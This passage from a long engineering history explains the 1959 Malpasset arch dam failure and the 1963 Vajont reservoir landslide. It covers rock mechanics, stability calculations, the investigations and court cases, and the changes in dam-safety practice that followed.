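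The last survey was in July 1959, after the lake had risen another 6.5 metres. It showed that the lower part of the dam had moved downstream by 13 to 17 millimetres. That was not alarming in itself, but the targets, which had earlier moved more or less straight downstream, were now also drifting towards the left bank. Duffaut and Larouzée call this change of direction conspicuous, though Duffaut had earlier described it as slight, and Prévot, Carrère and colleagues (2021), in *Barrage de Malpasset L'accident du 2 décembre 1959*, consider the movement almost symmetrical. An expert looking for trouble might have asked for another survey, but it is hard to believe that these readings alone would have led anyone to empty the lake.

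No expert examined the results before the dam broke. They reached the Génie Rural in November, four months late. It passed them to the prefect, the state's representative in the department, and they went into the files. Coyne's firm received its copy either shortly before the failure or after it. According to the University of the West of England, Pierre Londe, an engineer at the firm who later did much to explain the failure, thought that instruments in the foundation and the concrete would probably have given several months' warning.

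In mid-November water began to seep from the right bank, about 20 metres downstream of the dam. The guard, André Ferro, also noticed cracks in the concrete apron at the foot of the dam. Then it rained for five days. On 30 November the Génie Rural asked to open the bottom valve, but the Ponts et Chaussées refused, because the water would have damaged a motorway bridge under construction a kilometre downstream. The lake passed its normal level the next day. About ten officials met at the dam on the afternoon of 2 December, saw nothing wrong with it, and had the valve opened at about 6 p.m. The Génie Rural had scheduled a meeting with the firms that built the dam for 7 December.

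The valve could release 40 to 50 cubic metres a second, but about 150 were flowing in at the peak of the storm. Prévot and colleagues estimate that opening it on time, a day earlier, would have delayed the failure by only a few hours. The delay might have been longer, since the rain had nearly stopped by 2 December, but the lake would have reached the same level in some later storm. Ferro had just made his rounds and noticed nothing unusual when the dam broke at about 9:13 p.m., with the water 28 centimetres below the spillway.

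### What the flood uncovered

The flood stripped the soil and plants from the valley sides, so geologists could see the rock far better than anyone had before construction. It also swept away the site office, which held the builders' drawings of what they had actually dug and poured.

The lower part of the dam was still standing on the right bank and in the middle of the valley. On the left bank, only half of the thrust block remained, above a large notch where the hillside had lost about 30,000 cubic metres of rock. The notch had two flat faces that met like the covers of an open book. The upstream face followed the foliation, the parallel banding along which gneiss splits most easily. The downstream face was a fault that nobody had suspected, about a metre thick, with bands of finely crushed rock along its edges. The fault sloped upstream at 40 to 45 degrees, passed about 15 metres beneath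 the dam and came to the surface just downstream.

Several findings ruled out a fault in the dam itself. The concrete was good, and computer calculations six years later confirmed Coyne's stress analysis. The largest blocks the flood carried away still had a layer of rock stuck to their undersides, so the rock had broken while its joint with the concrete held.

Surveyors found that the surviving part of the arch had turned in one piece around its right-hand end, by up to 60 centimetres. The thrust block had shifted by about 2 metres, twice as far as this rotation would explain, so something had pushed it separately. A crack up to half a metre wide had opened along the upstream foot of the dam on the right bank as the concrete moved downstream and the rock behind it stayed in place. When a dry spring in 1962 emptied the pools around the ruins, investigators dug a small tunnel under the concrete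 and found that the crack continued down into the rock.

Some opening at this point is normal, because the water pushes an arch dam downstream and the rock upstream cannot follow. At Vouglans, a later French arch dam on much stronger rock, engineers measured an opening of a few millimetres. To find out why Malpasset had moved so far, a team from EDF, the national electricity company, cut a tunnel and three smaller openings into the rock and pushed the walls apart with jacks. They obtained a stiffness of around 1,000 megapascals. Under a pressure of 5 megapascals, or 50 times atmospheric pressure, ten metres of such rock would shorten by 5 centimetres. EDF repeated the test at seven other dam sites. All gave higher values, many of them about ten times higher. Duffaut cautions that the jacks pressed on too small an area to give a reliable absolute value, but the comparison is fair because the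 same team used the same method everywhere. The team could not test the most important rock, because that wedge was missing.

### Rock that closes under pressure

Pierre Habib supervised the decisive experiments at the École Polytechnique in Paris. Jean Bernaix, whose 1967 thesis reports the work in detail, crushed cylinders of Malpasset gneiss 10, 35 and 60 millimetres across. On average the rock was about as strong as concrete, but the results varied widely and depended strongly on the size of the sample, as one would expect of rock with cracks at every scale.

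Habib wondered whether the thrust of the dam could have closed those cracks. The usual test drives water from one end of a core to the other, but the gneiss let so little through that the result was unreliable, because some water might leak past the sides. His team therefore drilled a hole partway down the middle of each core and made water flow between the hole and the outer surface. Higher pressure outside squeezed the cracks shut, and higher pressure inside opened them.

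Many rocks become somewhat less permeable under pressure. Habib measured the permeability of each sample with water pushing outwards at 1 bar, about atmospheric pressure, and with water pressing inwards at 50 bars. Some compact limestones were equally permeable in both tests. The other rocks, apart from the Malpasset samples, were less permeable in the second test by a factor of less than 10 or 20. For the Malpasset samples, the factor could be more than 100.

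The laboratory pressures were realistic. In a simple circular arch, the stress in the concrete is the water pressure times the radius divided by the thickness. Halfway down Malpasset, the water pressure was about 0.3 megapascals, the radius up to 105 metres and the thickness about 4 metres, which gives a stress of at most 8 megapascals. The real stress was lower, because the dam also resisted the water by bending from top to bottom, but it was comparable to the 5 megapascals (50 bars) that Habib applied.

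### How the abutment gave way

Jean Bellier, Coyne's partner, published the first full explanation in July 1967, and Marcel Mary, one of the court's experts, repeated it in a book the following year. Specialists still broadly accept it.

As the lake rose, the arch pushed harder into the left bank. This closed the cracks in the rock in line with the thrust and made that rock ten or perhaps a hundred times less permeable. The banding of the gneiss added to the effect. Vincent Maury, another doctoral student at the École Polytechnique, showed that layered rock can carry a load deeper and in a narrower band than uniform rock does. The compressed rock formed a nearly watertight wall inside the hill, in effect an underground extension of the dam. Meanwhile, the soft rock let the arch shift slightly downstream, which opened cracks just upstream of its foot, and lake water entered them.

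Darcy's law shows why this was dangerous. The same flow has to pass through each stretch of rock along the water's path, so the drop in pressure across a stretch is proportional to its length divided by its permeability. If water crosses two equally long stretches of rock with the same permeability, it loses half its pressure in the first. If the second stretch has been squeezed and is ten times less permeable, the water loses only 9 percent in the first, and if it is a hundred times less permeable, 1 percent. Almost the full pressure of the lake then acts deep inside the abutment. Hardly any water comes out downstream, so the hillside looks dry and sound.

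This pressure acted on the wedge of rock between the foliation surface upstream and the fault downstream. Prévot and colleagues put both slopes at about 45 degrees, in opposite directions, so the two surfaces met at roughly a right angle in cross-section. Because water pushes perpendicular to any surface it touches, the water on the foliation surface pushed the wedge up the slope of the fault.

The forces can be estimated for a simplified wedge of rock 15 metres deep and 30 metres wide at the top, with its upstream edge under 30 metres of water. Full lake pressure on the upstream surface pushes each metre of the wedge's length up the fault with about 800 tonnes, while the weight of the rock pulls it back down with about 420 tonnes. At half the pressure, as in evenly permeable rock, the push is about 400 tonnes and the weight is just enough to hold the wedge. This calculation leaves out the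 thrust of the dam, which also pushed the wedge, and friction, which held it back, but it shows that the squeezing of the rock could determine whether the hillside moved.

When the wedge slid upwards and out towards the valley, the lower left part of the dam lost its support. The arch was still intact higher up and transferred its load to the thrust block, which was too light to resist it and slid 2 metres. This moved the ends of the arch apart, so the dam could no longer work as an arch. The upper part snapped near the middle, the sections on the left were carried away with the rock beneath them, and those on the right toppled or broke off where they stood. The flow peaked at roughly 30,000 cubic metres a second.

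Engineers still disagree about how much the soft rock contributed to the failure and how much the loss of permeability did. The two worked together, since the softness helped open the cracks that let water in, and the squeezed rock, now less permeable, kept it from getting out. In 1982, specialists from France, Portugal and Germany reviewed the evidence again at a colloquium at Purdue University in Indiana and agreed with the mechanism that Bellier and Mary had described.

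### Londe's wedge

Coyne died a few months after the disaster without understanding why his dam had failed. Londe took over the research at the firm and in 1965 published a way to check whether a block of rock in an abutment could move. He considered a block with one face at the surface and three inner faces, each along a plane of weakness. Besides the resistance of the planes, five forces act on the block: its weight W, the thrust of the dam Q, and the water forces U₁, U₂ and U₃, one on each inner face.

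The engineer adds up these forces and works out which of the block's three faces they hold closed. If all three stay closed, the block cannot slide. If water and thrust open one face, the block can slide along the line where the other two meet. If two open, it can slide on the remaining plane, and if all three open, it lifts off. For each kind of slide, the engineer compares the available friction with the force driving the block. The engineer has to repeat the calculation for every block that the known joints and faults could cut out, including blocks not visible from the surface.

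The case of a single plane shows how strongly the answer depends on the water. Let N be the force that presses the block onto the plane, U the water force that pushes it off, T the force that drives it along the plane, and φ the angle of friction. With no cohesion,

factor of safety = (N − U) tan φ / T

For N = 100, T = 50 and φ = 35°, in any unit of force, the factor falls as follows:

| Water force U | Factor of safety |
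|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 1.12 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.84 |

The block slides once the water carries about 29 percent of the load on the plane. If drains halve a water force U of 40, the factor of safety rises from 0.84 to 1.12. The table overstates the stability of a site like Malpasset because it holds the driving force T constant. At Malpasset, water on the upstream face of the wedge increased T while water on the fault reduced the friction. If T rises from 50 to 70 while U is 40, the factor of safety drops to 0.60.

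The accuracy of such a calculation depends on its inputs, so engineers had to learn to measure them. At Vouglans they applied Londe's method to a block between two upright joints and a horizontal one. Slides by the French dam committee, CFBR (2014), show that they drilled along the horizontal joint, sheared it in place, and found that the friction did not depend on the size of the test, unlike the strength of whole rock, which Bernaix had found to vary with size.

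### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Three panels of six members each investigated the failure. Three days after the disaster, the ministries appointed the first, which consisted of engineers and so called in Jean Goguel for the geology. A court in Draguignan appointed the second a week later to establish who was responsible. In February 1961 the court's panel blamed Coyne's firm for investigating the ground too little and the Génie Rural for neglecting the dam once it was built. It noted that engineers had known about uplift since a gravity dam at Bouzey in eastern France failed in 1895.

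The two panels disagreed, and the Génie Rural asked for another opinion. In May 1962 the court named six new experts, including Mary and a young professor of soil mechanics, Jean Biarez. They agreed that water under the dam had caused the failure, but argued that no one could have predicted it. Nobody had known that pressure could make rock so much less permeable, and researchers discovered it only with methods developed while the case was under way. The standards of the 1950s also did not require mechanical tests of the ground.

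The trial opened on 21 October 1964. Coyne was dead, and the only defendants were a chief engineer of the Génie Rural and the director of the company that had surveyed the dam. On 24 October the court brought all 18 experts together, and 14 of them said the failure had been unforeseeable. According to Duffaut, Biarez was the only one who spoke correctly about water pressure in rock, so the vote may reflect what French engineers understood in 1964 as much as what they could have known in 1952.

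The court acquitted both men that November. The victims' families obtained a second trial in 1965, which also ended in acquittals, and an appeal court upheld the result in April 1966. On 7 December 1967 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, concluded that nobody had committed a fault at any stage. The administrative courts took until 1971 to clear the builders. As the dam's owner, the department was liable for the damage even without fault, which it thought unjust.

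The courts had a reasonable basis for their finding, because they judged the defendants by the practice of the time. Several arch dams built for EDF after equally brief surveys were standing safely. The peculiar behaviour of the gneiss was a real discovery, but the engineers could have reduced the danger without knowing about it. Drains would have relieved the water pressure whatever its cause, piezometers would have measured it, and a slow first filling with regular surveys would have allowed time to react. These precautions already existed, but engineers did not think an arch dam needed all of them. Jean Goguel wrote to *Le Monde* in March 1965 that a complex chain of misjudgments had led to the disaster, and regretted that nobody at the trial had asked what had misled Coyne.

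Duffaut and Larouzée have since tried to answer that question by listing 21 human and organisational failures, 16 of which they classify as within the control of the people involved. Some items, such as the lack of a telephone in the guard's house, had no effect on whether the dam broke, so the count should not be taken too literally. Their more useful point is that nobody was responsible for putting the information together. Corroy knew that the rock was uneven, the surveyors had the measurements, Ferro had seen the cracks, and Coyne, who might have made sense of it all, was no longer employed to review it.

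### What changed

Engineers began to drain the abutments of arch dams. In 1966 Londe and his colleague Francis Sabarly used the Malpasset findings to work out where the grout and drains should go. Builders had usually placed the grout curtain close to the foot of the dam. Londe and Sabarly moved it well upstream and put a line of drains behind it. Over the following years, owners around the world added drains and piezometers to many existing arch dams.

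EDF made its jacking test routine at every dam site and never again found rock as soft as at Malpasset. Engineers started to fill new reservoirs in stages, pausing at each level to see how the dam behaved. They also hung pendulums in arch dams to detect small movements quickly. They measured foundation movements with an inverted pendulum, a wire anchored deep in the rock and held upright by a float. Engineers in Portugal and Switzerland had introduced this instrument only in 1958, four years after construction of Malpasset ended.

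The disaster also helped to turn rock mechanics, the study of how rock deforms, breaks and carries water, into a discipline of its own, although the subject already existed. Joseph Talobre, EDF's specialist, had published a textbook called *La mécanique des roches* in 1957, but he had worked mainly on tunnels, and few dam engineers had used his methods. After 1959 Londe and Habib set up a series of doctoral projects on fractured rock, including one by Claude Louis on how water flows through its cracks. An international society for the subject was founded in Salzburg in 1962, when the field already had practitioners. An EDF director told the trial in 1964 that rock mechanics was a science in its infancy, and that he was tempted to say Malpasset had given birth to it. Duffaut (2013) reports in *The traps behind the failure of Malpasset arch dam, France, in 1959* that most of the studies that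 came out of Malpasset appeared within a decade.

The society held its first congress in Lisbon. Larouzée and Duffaut date it to 1964, but Goguel gives 1966, which matches the date of the paper Londe and Sabarly presented there. A French committee followed in 1967. In 1973 Londe wrote a guide to rock foundations for ICOLD, which reissued an updated version twenty years later.

A decree of 13 June 1966 created a permanent technical committee to review dams under any ministry, closing the gap in French law that had exempted Malpasset from such review. Prévot and colleagues date the committee to 1967, perhaps because it started work then. It had eight members, two from each of the three ministries concerned and two independent experts, one of them a geologist. It examined the plans of every dam more than 20 metres high and followed its construction and operation. A circular of 14 August 1970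 then made owners responsible for monitoring and maintaining any dam that could endanger the public, and required the state to check that they did.

From 1968, owners of dams more than 20 metres high that held more than 15 million cubic metres also had to prepare for a failure. They had to calculate how far and fast the flood would travel, install sirens in the area it would reach within 15 minutes, and plan the evacuation of everyone else in its path. Fréjus had no such plan in 1959. Ferro would have had to walk to the old construction site to use a telephone, and the flood destroyed his house almost at once. Electricity network records show that the water cut a power line near the dam at 9:13 p.m. and another at the entrance to Fréjus at 9:34. About 100 people died in the town, most of them in the low districts south of the railway. The old centre, on a hill a short walk away, stayed almost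 entirely dry.

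## Vajont, 1963: a landslide into a reservoir

When Malpasset broke in December 1959, Vajont (also spelled Vaiont) had been complete for less than three months and was still empty. It was also a thin arch dam, 22 metres thick at the base and 3.4 metres at the crest, but four times as tall as Malpasset. Its builders had taken care over the abutments but had looked much less closely at the mountain beside the reservoir. In 1958 two of their experts agreed to strengthen the valley sides just downstream with nails and rock anchors, and the dam and its abutments later withstood loads far greater than those in the design.

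### The gorge below Monte Toc

SADE, the electricity monopoly in north-eastern Italy, planned Vajont as the main reservoir in a network that fed the power stations of the Piave valley. The deep, narrow gorge seemed ideal. According to *The Vajont Landslide* (Genevois and Tecca, 2013), the geologist Giorgio Dal Piaz recommended the site in 1928 and kept endorsing it in later reports as the planned height of the dam grew from 180 metres to 202 and then 266. The national council for public works approved the final design in June 1957, five months after construction had begun, but asked for more geological surveys. The full lake would hold 150 million cubic metres, with its surface 722.5 metres above sea level and the foot of the dam at about 464 metres. SADE recorded all lake levels as heights above sea level.

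The northern slope of Monte Toc formed the left bank of the lake. Dal Piaz examined it in 1958 for a new road and expected only small rockfalls. On 22 March 1959, about 3 million cubic metres of ground slid into Pontesei, another new reservoir in the network, a few kilometres away. The slide raised a wave about 20 metres high and killed one person. Carlo Semenza, who had designed Vajont, wanted to know whether the same thing could happen there. He consulted Leopold Müller, an Austrian specialist in rock mechanics who had reported in 1957 that the rock on the left side was poor. Müller had two young geologists, Franco Giudici and Semenza's son Edoardo, map the valley.

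In June 1960 Franco Giudici and Edoardo Semenza proposed that the left bank held a huge ancient landslide. Semenza had found a layer of crushed rock in the left wall of the gorge. An isolated hill on the right bank, the Colle Isolato, was made of rock that matched the left bank and rested on river gravel, as if part of Monte Toc had once slid across the gorge. Dal Piaz did not consider the hypothesis and repeated in July that only small, slow movements were possible. The geophysicist Pietro Caloi had measured how fast seismic waves travelled through the slope and concluded that it was solid rock under 10 to 12 metres of loose debris. Crews drilled three boreholes that summer and did not find a sliding surface.

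### Three fillings

SADE had been filling the lake since February 1960 when the slope began to move noticeably in late September. In October an M-shaped crack about 2 kilometres long opened high on the mountain, marking out a mass about 1.7 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide. On 4 November, with the lake level at about 650 metres, some 700,000 cubic metres of rock fell into the lake near the dam. The whole slope had been creeping by up to about 30 millimetres a day.

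SADE lowered the lake to 600 metres by January 1961. It also dug a bypass tunnel so it could still control the water upstream if a landslide cut the lake in two. Müller had sketched a huge mass on a deep sliding surface in November, and in February 1961 he estimated its volume at 200 million cubic metres. He saw no way to stabilise it, but he thought it consisted of separate parts that would come down at different times. Others doubted that the slide was deep. Francesco Penta, a member of the official commission that supervised the project, concluded in October 1961 that it was shallow and possibly dormant.

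The slope had stopped moving after SADE lowered the lake, which suggested that the operators could manage the landslide by adjusting the lake level. They would raise the lake gradually, let the slope creep, and lower the lake again whenever the creep became too fast.

| Filling | Highest lake level | Movement of the slope | Lake then lowered to |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 1960 | 650 m | Up to about 30 mm a day | 600 m |
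| October 1961 to November 1962 | 700 m | 1 to 2 mm a day, then about 15 | 647.5 m |
| April to September 1963 | 710 m | Accelerated from early August until it failed | About 700 m on 9 October |

The second filling seemed to confirm the method. The lake rose 50 metres higher than before, yet the slope crept more slowly. When the creep sped up in November 1962, SADE lowered the lake and the movement died away again.

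However, the engineers had largely overlooked the rain. Dykes and Bromhead (2018) point out in *New, simplified and improved interpretation of the Vaiont landslide mechanics* that every large acceleration followed heavy rain, whatever the lake level. About 425 millimetres fell at the nearby village of Erto in October 1960. In the first four days of November the rain stopped and the slope slowed, although the lake was still rising. Another 360 millimetres fell within 20 days just before the acceleration of November 1962. Each time SADE lowered the lake, the weather had also turned drier, so two episodes could not show whether the lower lake or the drier weather had slowed the slope.

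SADE also could not lower the lake quickly in an emergency. The outlets were not built for it, and a rapid drop in water level can itself cause a landslide, because the lake stops supporting the slope before the water inside the slope has drained out.

Carlo Semenza died in October 1961. His successor, Alberico Biadene, did not consult Müller or Edoardo Semenza again, and nobody investigated the ground further. Technicians kept recording movements, rainfall and the water levels in the slope, but apparently nobody analysed the figures until after the disaster. In March 1963 the state took over the power companies, and Biadene was left to make decisions largely alone. That month the operators asked for permission to fill the lake to 715 metres. A dry winter had cut the output of the other hydroelectric plants, which may have added to the pressure to fill the lake.

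### The model test

SADE had also tried to find out how large a wave a landslide would cause. In January 1961 it asked its own hydraulics laboratory at Nove, directed by Augusto Ghetti of the University of Padua, to build a 1:200 scale model of the lake. According to Genevois and Tecca, the assumptions were that two landslides of 20 to 40 million cubic metres each would come down one after the other, with the lake at 680 or 720 metres, and that rounded gravel would represent the rock.

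Volumes in a 1:200 model shrink by a factor of 200 cubed, or 8 million, so each landslide became 2.5 to 5 cubic metres of gravel. Because gravity drives the waves, times shrink by the square root of 200, or about 14. The fastest landslide that Ghetti tested lasted about four seconds in the model, equivalent to one minute at full scale, which people on the project considered unrealistically fast. At full scale, this landslide would send water about 30 metres up the banks. With the lake at 700 metres, only about 20,000 cubic metres would spill over the dam, and in July 1962 SADE adopted 700 metres as a safe level.

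The real landslide had a volume of about 270 million cubic metres. To reproduce it, the model would have needed 34 cubic metres of gravel, released all at once. Between 25 and 30 million cubic metres of water went over the dam, more than a thousand times the predicted amount. The assumed duration was close to most estimates for the real slide, which are between 30 and 50 seconds. The worst errors were in the assumed volume and in the assumption that the mass would fall in stages.

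The gravel probably made the result even milder. Loose grains spread out as they enter water and let some of it pass between them, whereas the real mass moved almost as a single block and pushed the water ahead of it. The later experiments also used a sliding surface with a flat lower part, based on Edoardo Semenza's cross-sections. A flat base slows a slide, but more recent work suggests that the real surface sloped towards the gorge all the way.

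SADE commissioned the tests three days before its consultant, Müller, reported his figure of 200 million cubic metres, so the first assumptions are understandable. Müller's belief that the mass would break up also gave some support to testing smaller slides. But the experiments continued until April 1962, which left more than a year to test a single slide of the size he had estimated. Ghetti's results showed the effects of two moderate landslides, and SADE used them to set a safe water level even though the mountain might fail differently. By September 1963 the lake was 10 metres above that level.

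### The night of 9 October

In July the mayor of Erto reported cloudy lake water, rumbling and tremors. The slope had been accelerating since early August, after about 200 millimetres of rain in ten days. The operators began to lower the lake on 27 September, but this time the creep did not slow. New cracks opened, and on 7 October officials ordered people to leave the slopes of Monte Toc. On the morning of 9 October, one of the engineers in charge wrote in a letter that conditions on the slope and road "make me think the worst". He hoped to lower the lake to 695 metres to leave some room for waves.

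The model test influenced even these last decisions. Civil engineers in the province of Belluno believed that anyone more than 30 metres above the lake was safe, and nobody evacuated Longarone, a town in the province 2 kilometres downstream of the dam. A telephone operator who had overheard many of the calls interrupted one to ask whether Longarone was in danger and was told it was not.

At 10:39 p.m. the slope came down in one piece. It moved about 400 metres, filled the gorge and ran partway up the other side. The slide's volume was nearly twice the lake's full capacity, and it drove out almost all the water for 1.8 kilometres upstream of the dam. The wave reached about 240 metres above the lake on the opposite bank and damaged houses in the village of Casso. Hungr and Aaron (2013), in *Stability and Failure Behaviour of the Vaiont Slide*, estimated that the water rose 140 metres above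 the dam, and other estimates go up to 175 metres. The dam lost the road along its crest and part of a parapet.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 1965 that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. A court nevertheless convicted three engineers in February 1968, one of whom won an appeal. The last lawsuits ended in 1997.

The engineers had known the outline of the landslide for three years, and Müller's estimate of its volume was only about a quarter too low. But Hungr and Aaron say that nobody anticipated its catastrophic speed. Landslides had caused large waves before, though none of those cases closely resembled Vajont. In 1771 a landslide into a lake at Alleghe, 29 kilometres away, raised a wave that destroyed several houses and part of a church. In 1958 about 30 million cubic metres of rock fell into Lituya Bay in Alaska and sent water 524 metres up the opposite slope, but probably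 few people in Italy had heard of it.

The operators could have seen that a full lake was dangerous without predicting the landslide's speed. Edoardo Semenza later estimated that even a slow landslide would have pushed up to 10 million cubic metres of water over the dam if the lake had been full. The operators could have kept the lake at 600 or 650 metres, where it held far less water, until they understood the slope. They would have lost a great deal of electricity, and the model test seemed to show that the precaution was unnecessary.

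The measurements of the creep may also have contained a forecast. In some slopes that are breaking up, the inverse of the speed falls along a straight line:

1 / speed = constant × (time of failure − present time)

If a slope speeds up from 10 to 20 millimetres a day in 20 days, the inverse of its speed falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and a straight line through those values reaches zero after another 20 days. Dykes and Bromhead report that the last 60 days at Vajont fit this pattern almost perfectly. However, Saito, after whom the effect is named, did not describe it until 1965, and the slope had already sped up and recovered twice. In September 1963 it would have been hard to know that the third acceleration was different.

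### Clay between the limestone beds

Monte Toc is mostly limestone, but thin layers of clay lie between some of the beds. These layers dip towards the gorge, and the landslide moved mainly along them. In the 1960s, Müller and another investigator, Broili, thought there was too little clay to matter. Hendron and Patton settled the question in *The Vaiont Slide, a Geotechnical Analysis Based on New Geologic Observations* (1985), a study for the US Army Corps of Engineers. They found continuous clay layers, some more than 15 centimetres thick.

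Such a layer resists sliding less if it has slid before. The strength of undisturbed clay is called its peak strength. After the clay has sheared for some distance, its flat particles lie parallel to the sliding surface, and its strength drops to a residual value. Clays under pressures like those at Vajont have peak friction angles of about 22° to 26°. Laboratory tests of the Vajont clay gave residual angles of 5° to 16°, and Hendron and Patton used an average of 10° to 12° to allow for places where rock touched rock. The coefficient of friction is 0.47 at 25° and 0.21 at 12°, so a clay layer can lose more than half its strength by sliding.

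Engineers have tried to work out from the slope itself which value applied before 1963. For a dry block with no cohesion on a plane inclined at an angle θ, Londe's calculation for a single plane reduces to

factor of safety = tan φ / tan θ

The slope failed in 1963, so its factor of safety must have been 1 at that time. An engineer who knows the shape of the sliding surface and the water pressure on it can use this to calculate the surface's friction angle at failure, but at Vajont both the shape and the water pressure are in dispute.

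### An old landslide or a new one?

Most researchers long agreed with Edoardo Semenza that the 1963 landslide was an old one that had started to move again. Hendron and Patton argued that the clay had sheared in prehistoric times and was already at its residual strength. In their account, the sliding surface was chair-shaped, with a steep back and a nearly flat seat beside the gorge. The lake raised the pore pressure in the seat, heavy rain raised it further, and the loss of effective stress set the mass moving. They calculated that the slope would have failed without rain if the lake had reached 722.5 metres, and that 350 millimetres of rain in 15 days could have made it unstable even without a lake.

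Hendron and Patton's account rests on Semenza's mapping, the strength of the clay and a few measurements of water in the slope. One of the four instruments in the ground at first recorded water levels up to 90 metres above the lake. They took this to mean that water under high pressure was pushing up on the base of the landslide.

But the clay could not have held the slope by itself. Hendron and Patton divided the mass into three parts and calculated the forces at the moment of failure, assuming a friction angle of 12° on the base, the lake at 710 metres and heavy rain. The forces driving the three parts downhill added up to about 95 million tonnes, and friction on the base resisted about 54 million, or 57 percent. The rest of the resistance had to come from solid rock at the eastern edge. The mass leaned against this rock because the beds also dip to the east.

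Dykes and Bromhead argue that there was no ancient landslide of this size and that the slope broke for the first time in 1963. Their main evidence is the shape of the sliding surface, which a three-dimensional reconstruction published by Bistacchi and colleagues in 2013 shows as a bowl that slopes towards the gorge throughout. In *The Vaiont landslide*, Dykes and Bromhead trace the idea that the surface was chair-shaped to two early mistakes. Geologists saw a chair-shaped fold in the cliffs above Longarone and assumed that it continued under Monte Toc. When the 1960 boreholes did not reveal the crushed layer, Semenza inferred that it ran almost flat beyond them, but the drillers had recovered less than a third of the core.

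The friction angle needed for stability depends heavily on the assumed shape of the slip surface. A simple chair needs only 8° to 12°, about the residual strength of the clay, so the calculation appears to confirm the old landslide that the chair was drawn to represent. For the bowl, Dykes and Bromhead calculate that the slope needed an average of at least 24.4° even when dry, and more with any water in it. At 12° the factor of safety would have been about 0.5, and the slope would have failed long before anyone built a dam.

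Other evidence fits a first-time slide. Caloi's seismic survey showed sound rock in 1959 and badly fractured rock a year later, as expected if the slope was breaking up for the first time. An old surface at residual strength would probably have slipped without such fracturing. After the main slide, a large block from the top of the slope slid down separately and came to rest with most of its trees still standing. If the slip surface had been chair-shaped, the lower part would have needed the weight of that block to push it forward.

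In *The Vaiont landslide*, Dykes and Bromhead also give other explanations for Semenza's field evidence. They attribute the crushed rock in the gorge to a fault, the loose material higher up to a glacier, and the Colle Isolato to an older but much smaller landslide. These explanations are plausible but do not rule out Semenza's.

The two accounts assign different roles to the lake. Its water supported the slope by pressing against its foot, but also entered the rock and reduced the friction. According to Dykes and Bromhead, the lake on balance lowered the factor of safety by at most 0.8 percent when it stood at 650 metres and 3 percent at 700. They think that rain did more, by collecting above the clay layers, and that the lake kept it from draining. This part of their account is the least certain, because nobody measured the water inside the moving mass. Even if they are right, a loss of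 3 percent could have been enough to bring down a slope that was already close to failure. Without the lake, the same landslide would have fallen into a thinly populated gorge and left Longarone untouched.

The case for a first-time slide seems stronger, though much of the sliding surface now lies under the debris and nobody can inspect it directly. In 2013, Hungr and Aaron still considered most of Hendron and Patton's conclusions valid, and they used boreholes drilled in 1964 to reconstruct a chair-like surface in the middle of the slope. But their results are hard to reconcile with an old landslide. With a friction angle of 12° on the base, the slope stayed standing in their analysis only if they gave the rock at the eastern edge considerable cohesion. An ancient landslide with the same outline would already have broken through that rock and destroyed most of its cohesion.

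### Where the speed came from

Most published estimates of the slide's top speed lie between 15 and 30 metres a second, and many researchers favour 25 to 30. An old landslide should not move that fast. If its clay is already at residual strength and is barely too weak to hold the slope, the driving force exceeds the friction only slightly, and the mass should creep.

The old-landslide account therefore requires a further loss of strength. Hendron and Patton adopted the idea that friction heated the water trapped in the clay. The water would have expanded but been unable to escape, so the pore pressure would have risen and removed much of the remaining friction. Hungr and Aaron suggest that the rock above the clay lost its cohesion as it bent and broke on the way down.

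A first-time slide needs no such addition, because the clay could fall from peak to residual strength. Dykes and Bromhead think that this happened gradually, in one part of the slope after another, from 1960 onwards. As the clay weakened, unbroken beds of limestone near the eastern edge carried more of the load. When the last of them snapped, the slope suddenly had about half the strength it needed. The acceleration of a simple block shows what follows:

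acceleration = g (sin θ − cos θ tan φ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With θ at 24.4° and φ at 12°, the block accelerates at just over 2 metres per second squared and reaches 25 metres per second in about 12 seconds, after travelling roughly 150 metres. The real mass moved about 400 metres, so it had enough room to reach that speed and stop again. Dykes and Bromhead accept that heating may have contributed, but do not think it was necessary.

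The landslide's speed is uncertain. Hungr and Aaron worked backwards from the wave and concluded that the slide probably never exceeded 10 metres a second. If it sped up and slowed down steadily, it would have needed about 80 seconds to travel 400 metres. Most other estimates of the duration are 50 seconds or less, which on the same assumption implies a top speed of at least 16 metres a second. Hungr and Aaron's figure is therefore probably too low, but the usual estimate of 25 to 30 metres a second may be somewhat too high.

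### Changing practice without an agreed explanation

Engineers changed how they treated reservoir banks long before this debate began. In both accounts, a large part of the mountainside slid on weak clay after rain and a rising lake had raised the water pressure, and it moved faster than anyone had predicted. Whichever account is right, that is enough reason to investigate the banks before building, drain doubtful slopes, and plan for the whole mass coming down at once. Genevois and Tecca call Vajont a turning point because developers had paid little attention to reservoir slopes before it and must now assess them.

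The Downie Slide, an ancient landslide on the Columbia River in British Columbia, was an early test. Its volume is about 1.5 billion cubic metres, more than five times that of Vajont. Geologists identified it in 1956, and the power company BC Hydro later wanted to build Revelstoke Dam downstream, which would create a reservoir that flooded the foot of the slide. The slide might then raise a great wave or block the valley, and water backing up behind the blockage might flood Mica Dam, about 70 kilometres to the north.

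According to the Canadian Geotechnical Society's *Downie Slide* (2017), the slide had to be stabilised before the dam could be built. Investigations and the first drainage works began in 1974. Between 1977 and 1981, workers installed the main drainage system, nearly 2.5 kilometres of tunnels with drain holes leading off them. By calculation, the drains made the slope almost 10 percent more stable, more than offsetting the effect of the lake. The margin is modest for so much work, but it is about three times the largest reduction in stability that Dykes and Bromhead attribute to the Vajont lake at 700 metres. The reservoir has operated safely for more than 30 years, and BC Hydro still monitors the slide and maintains the drains.

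Other developers also discovered landslides late. At Clyde Dam in New Zealand, engineers identified 17 large prehistoric landslides along the future reservoir while construction was under way. Petley (2013) reports in *Global Losses from Landslides Associated with Dams and Reservoirs* that stabilising and monitoring them cost about 300 million US dollars.

ICOLD set up a committee on reservoir slopes in 1993 and published *Reservoir Landslides* (Bulletin 124) in 2000, 37 years after Vajont. *Reservoir Landslides* advises developers to examine landslide hazards as thoroughly as floods and earthquakes, starting at the earliest stage of a project, because preventing a landslide is nearly always cheaper than stopping one. For a slope that could fail catastrophically, it recommends technical reviews until the slope is shown to have become permanently safer, if necessary for the life of the project.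 Its lessons from Vajont include the difficulty of predicting when a slope will fail, how fast it will move and how large a wave it will raise, so it asks engineers to consider the worst case.

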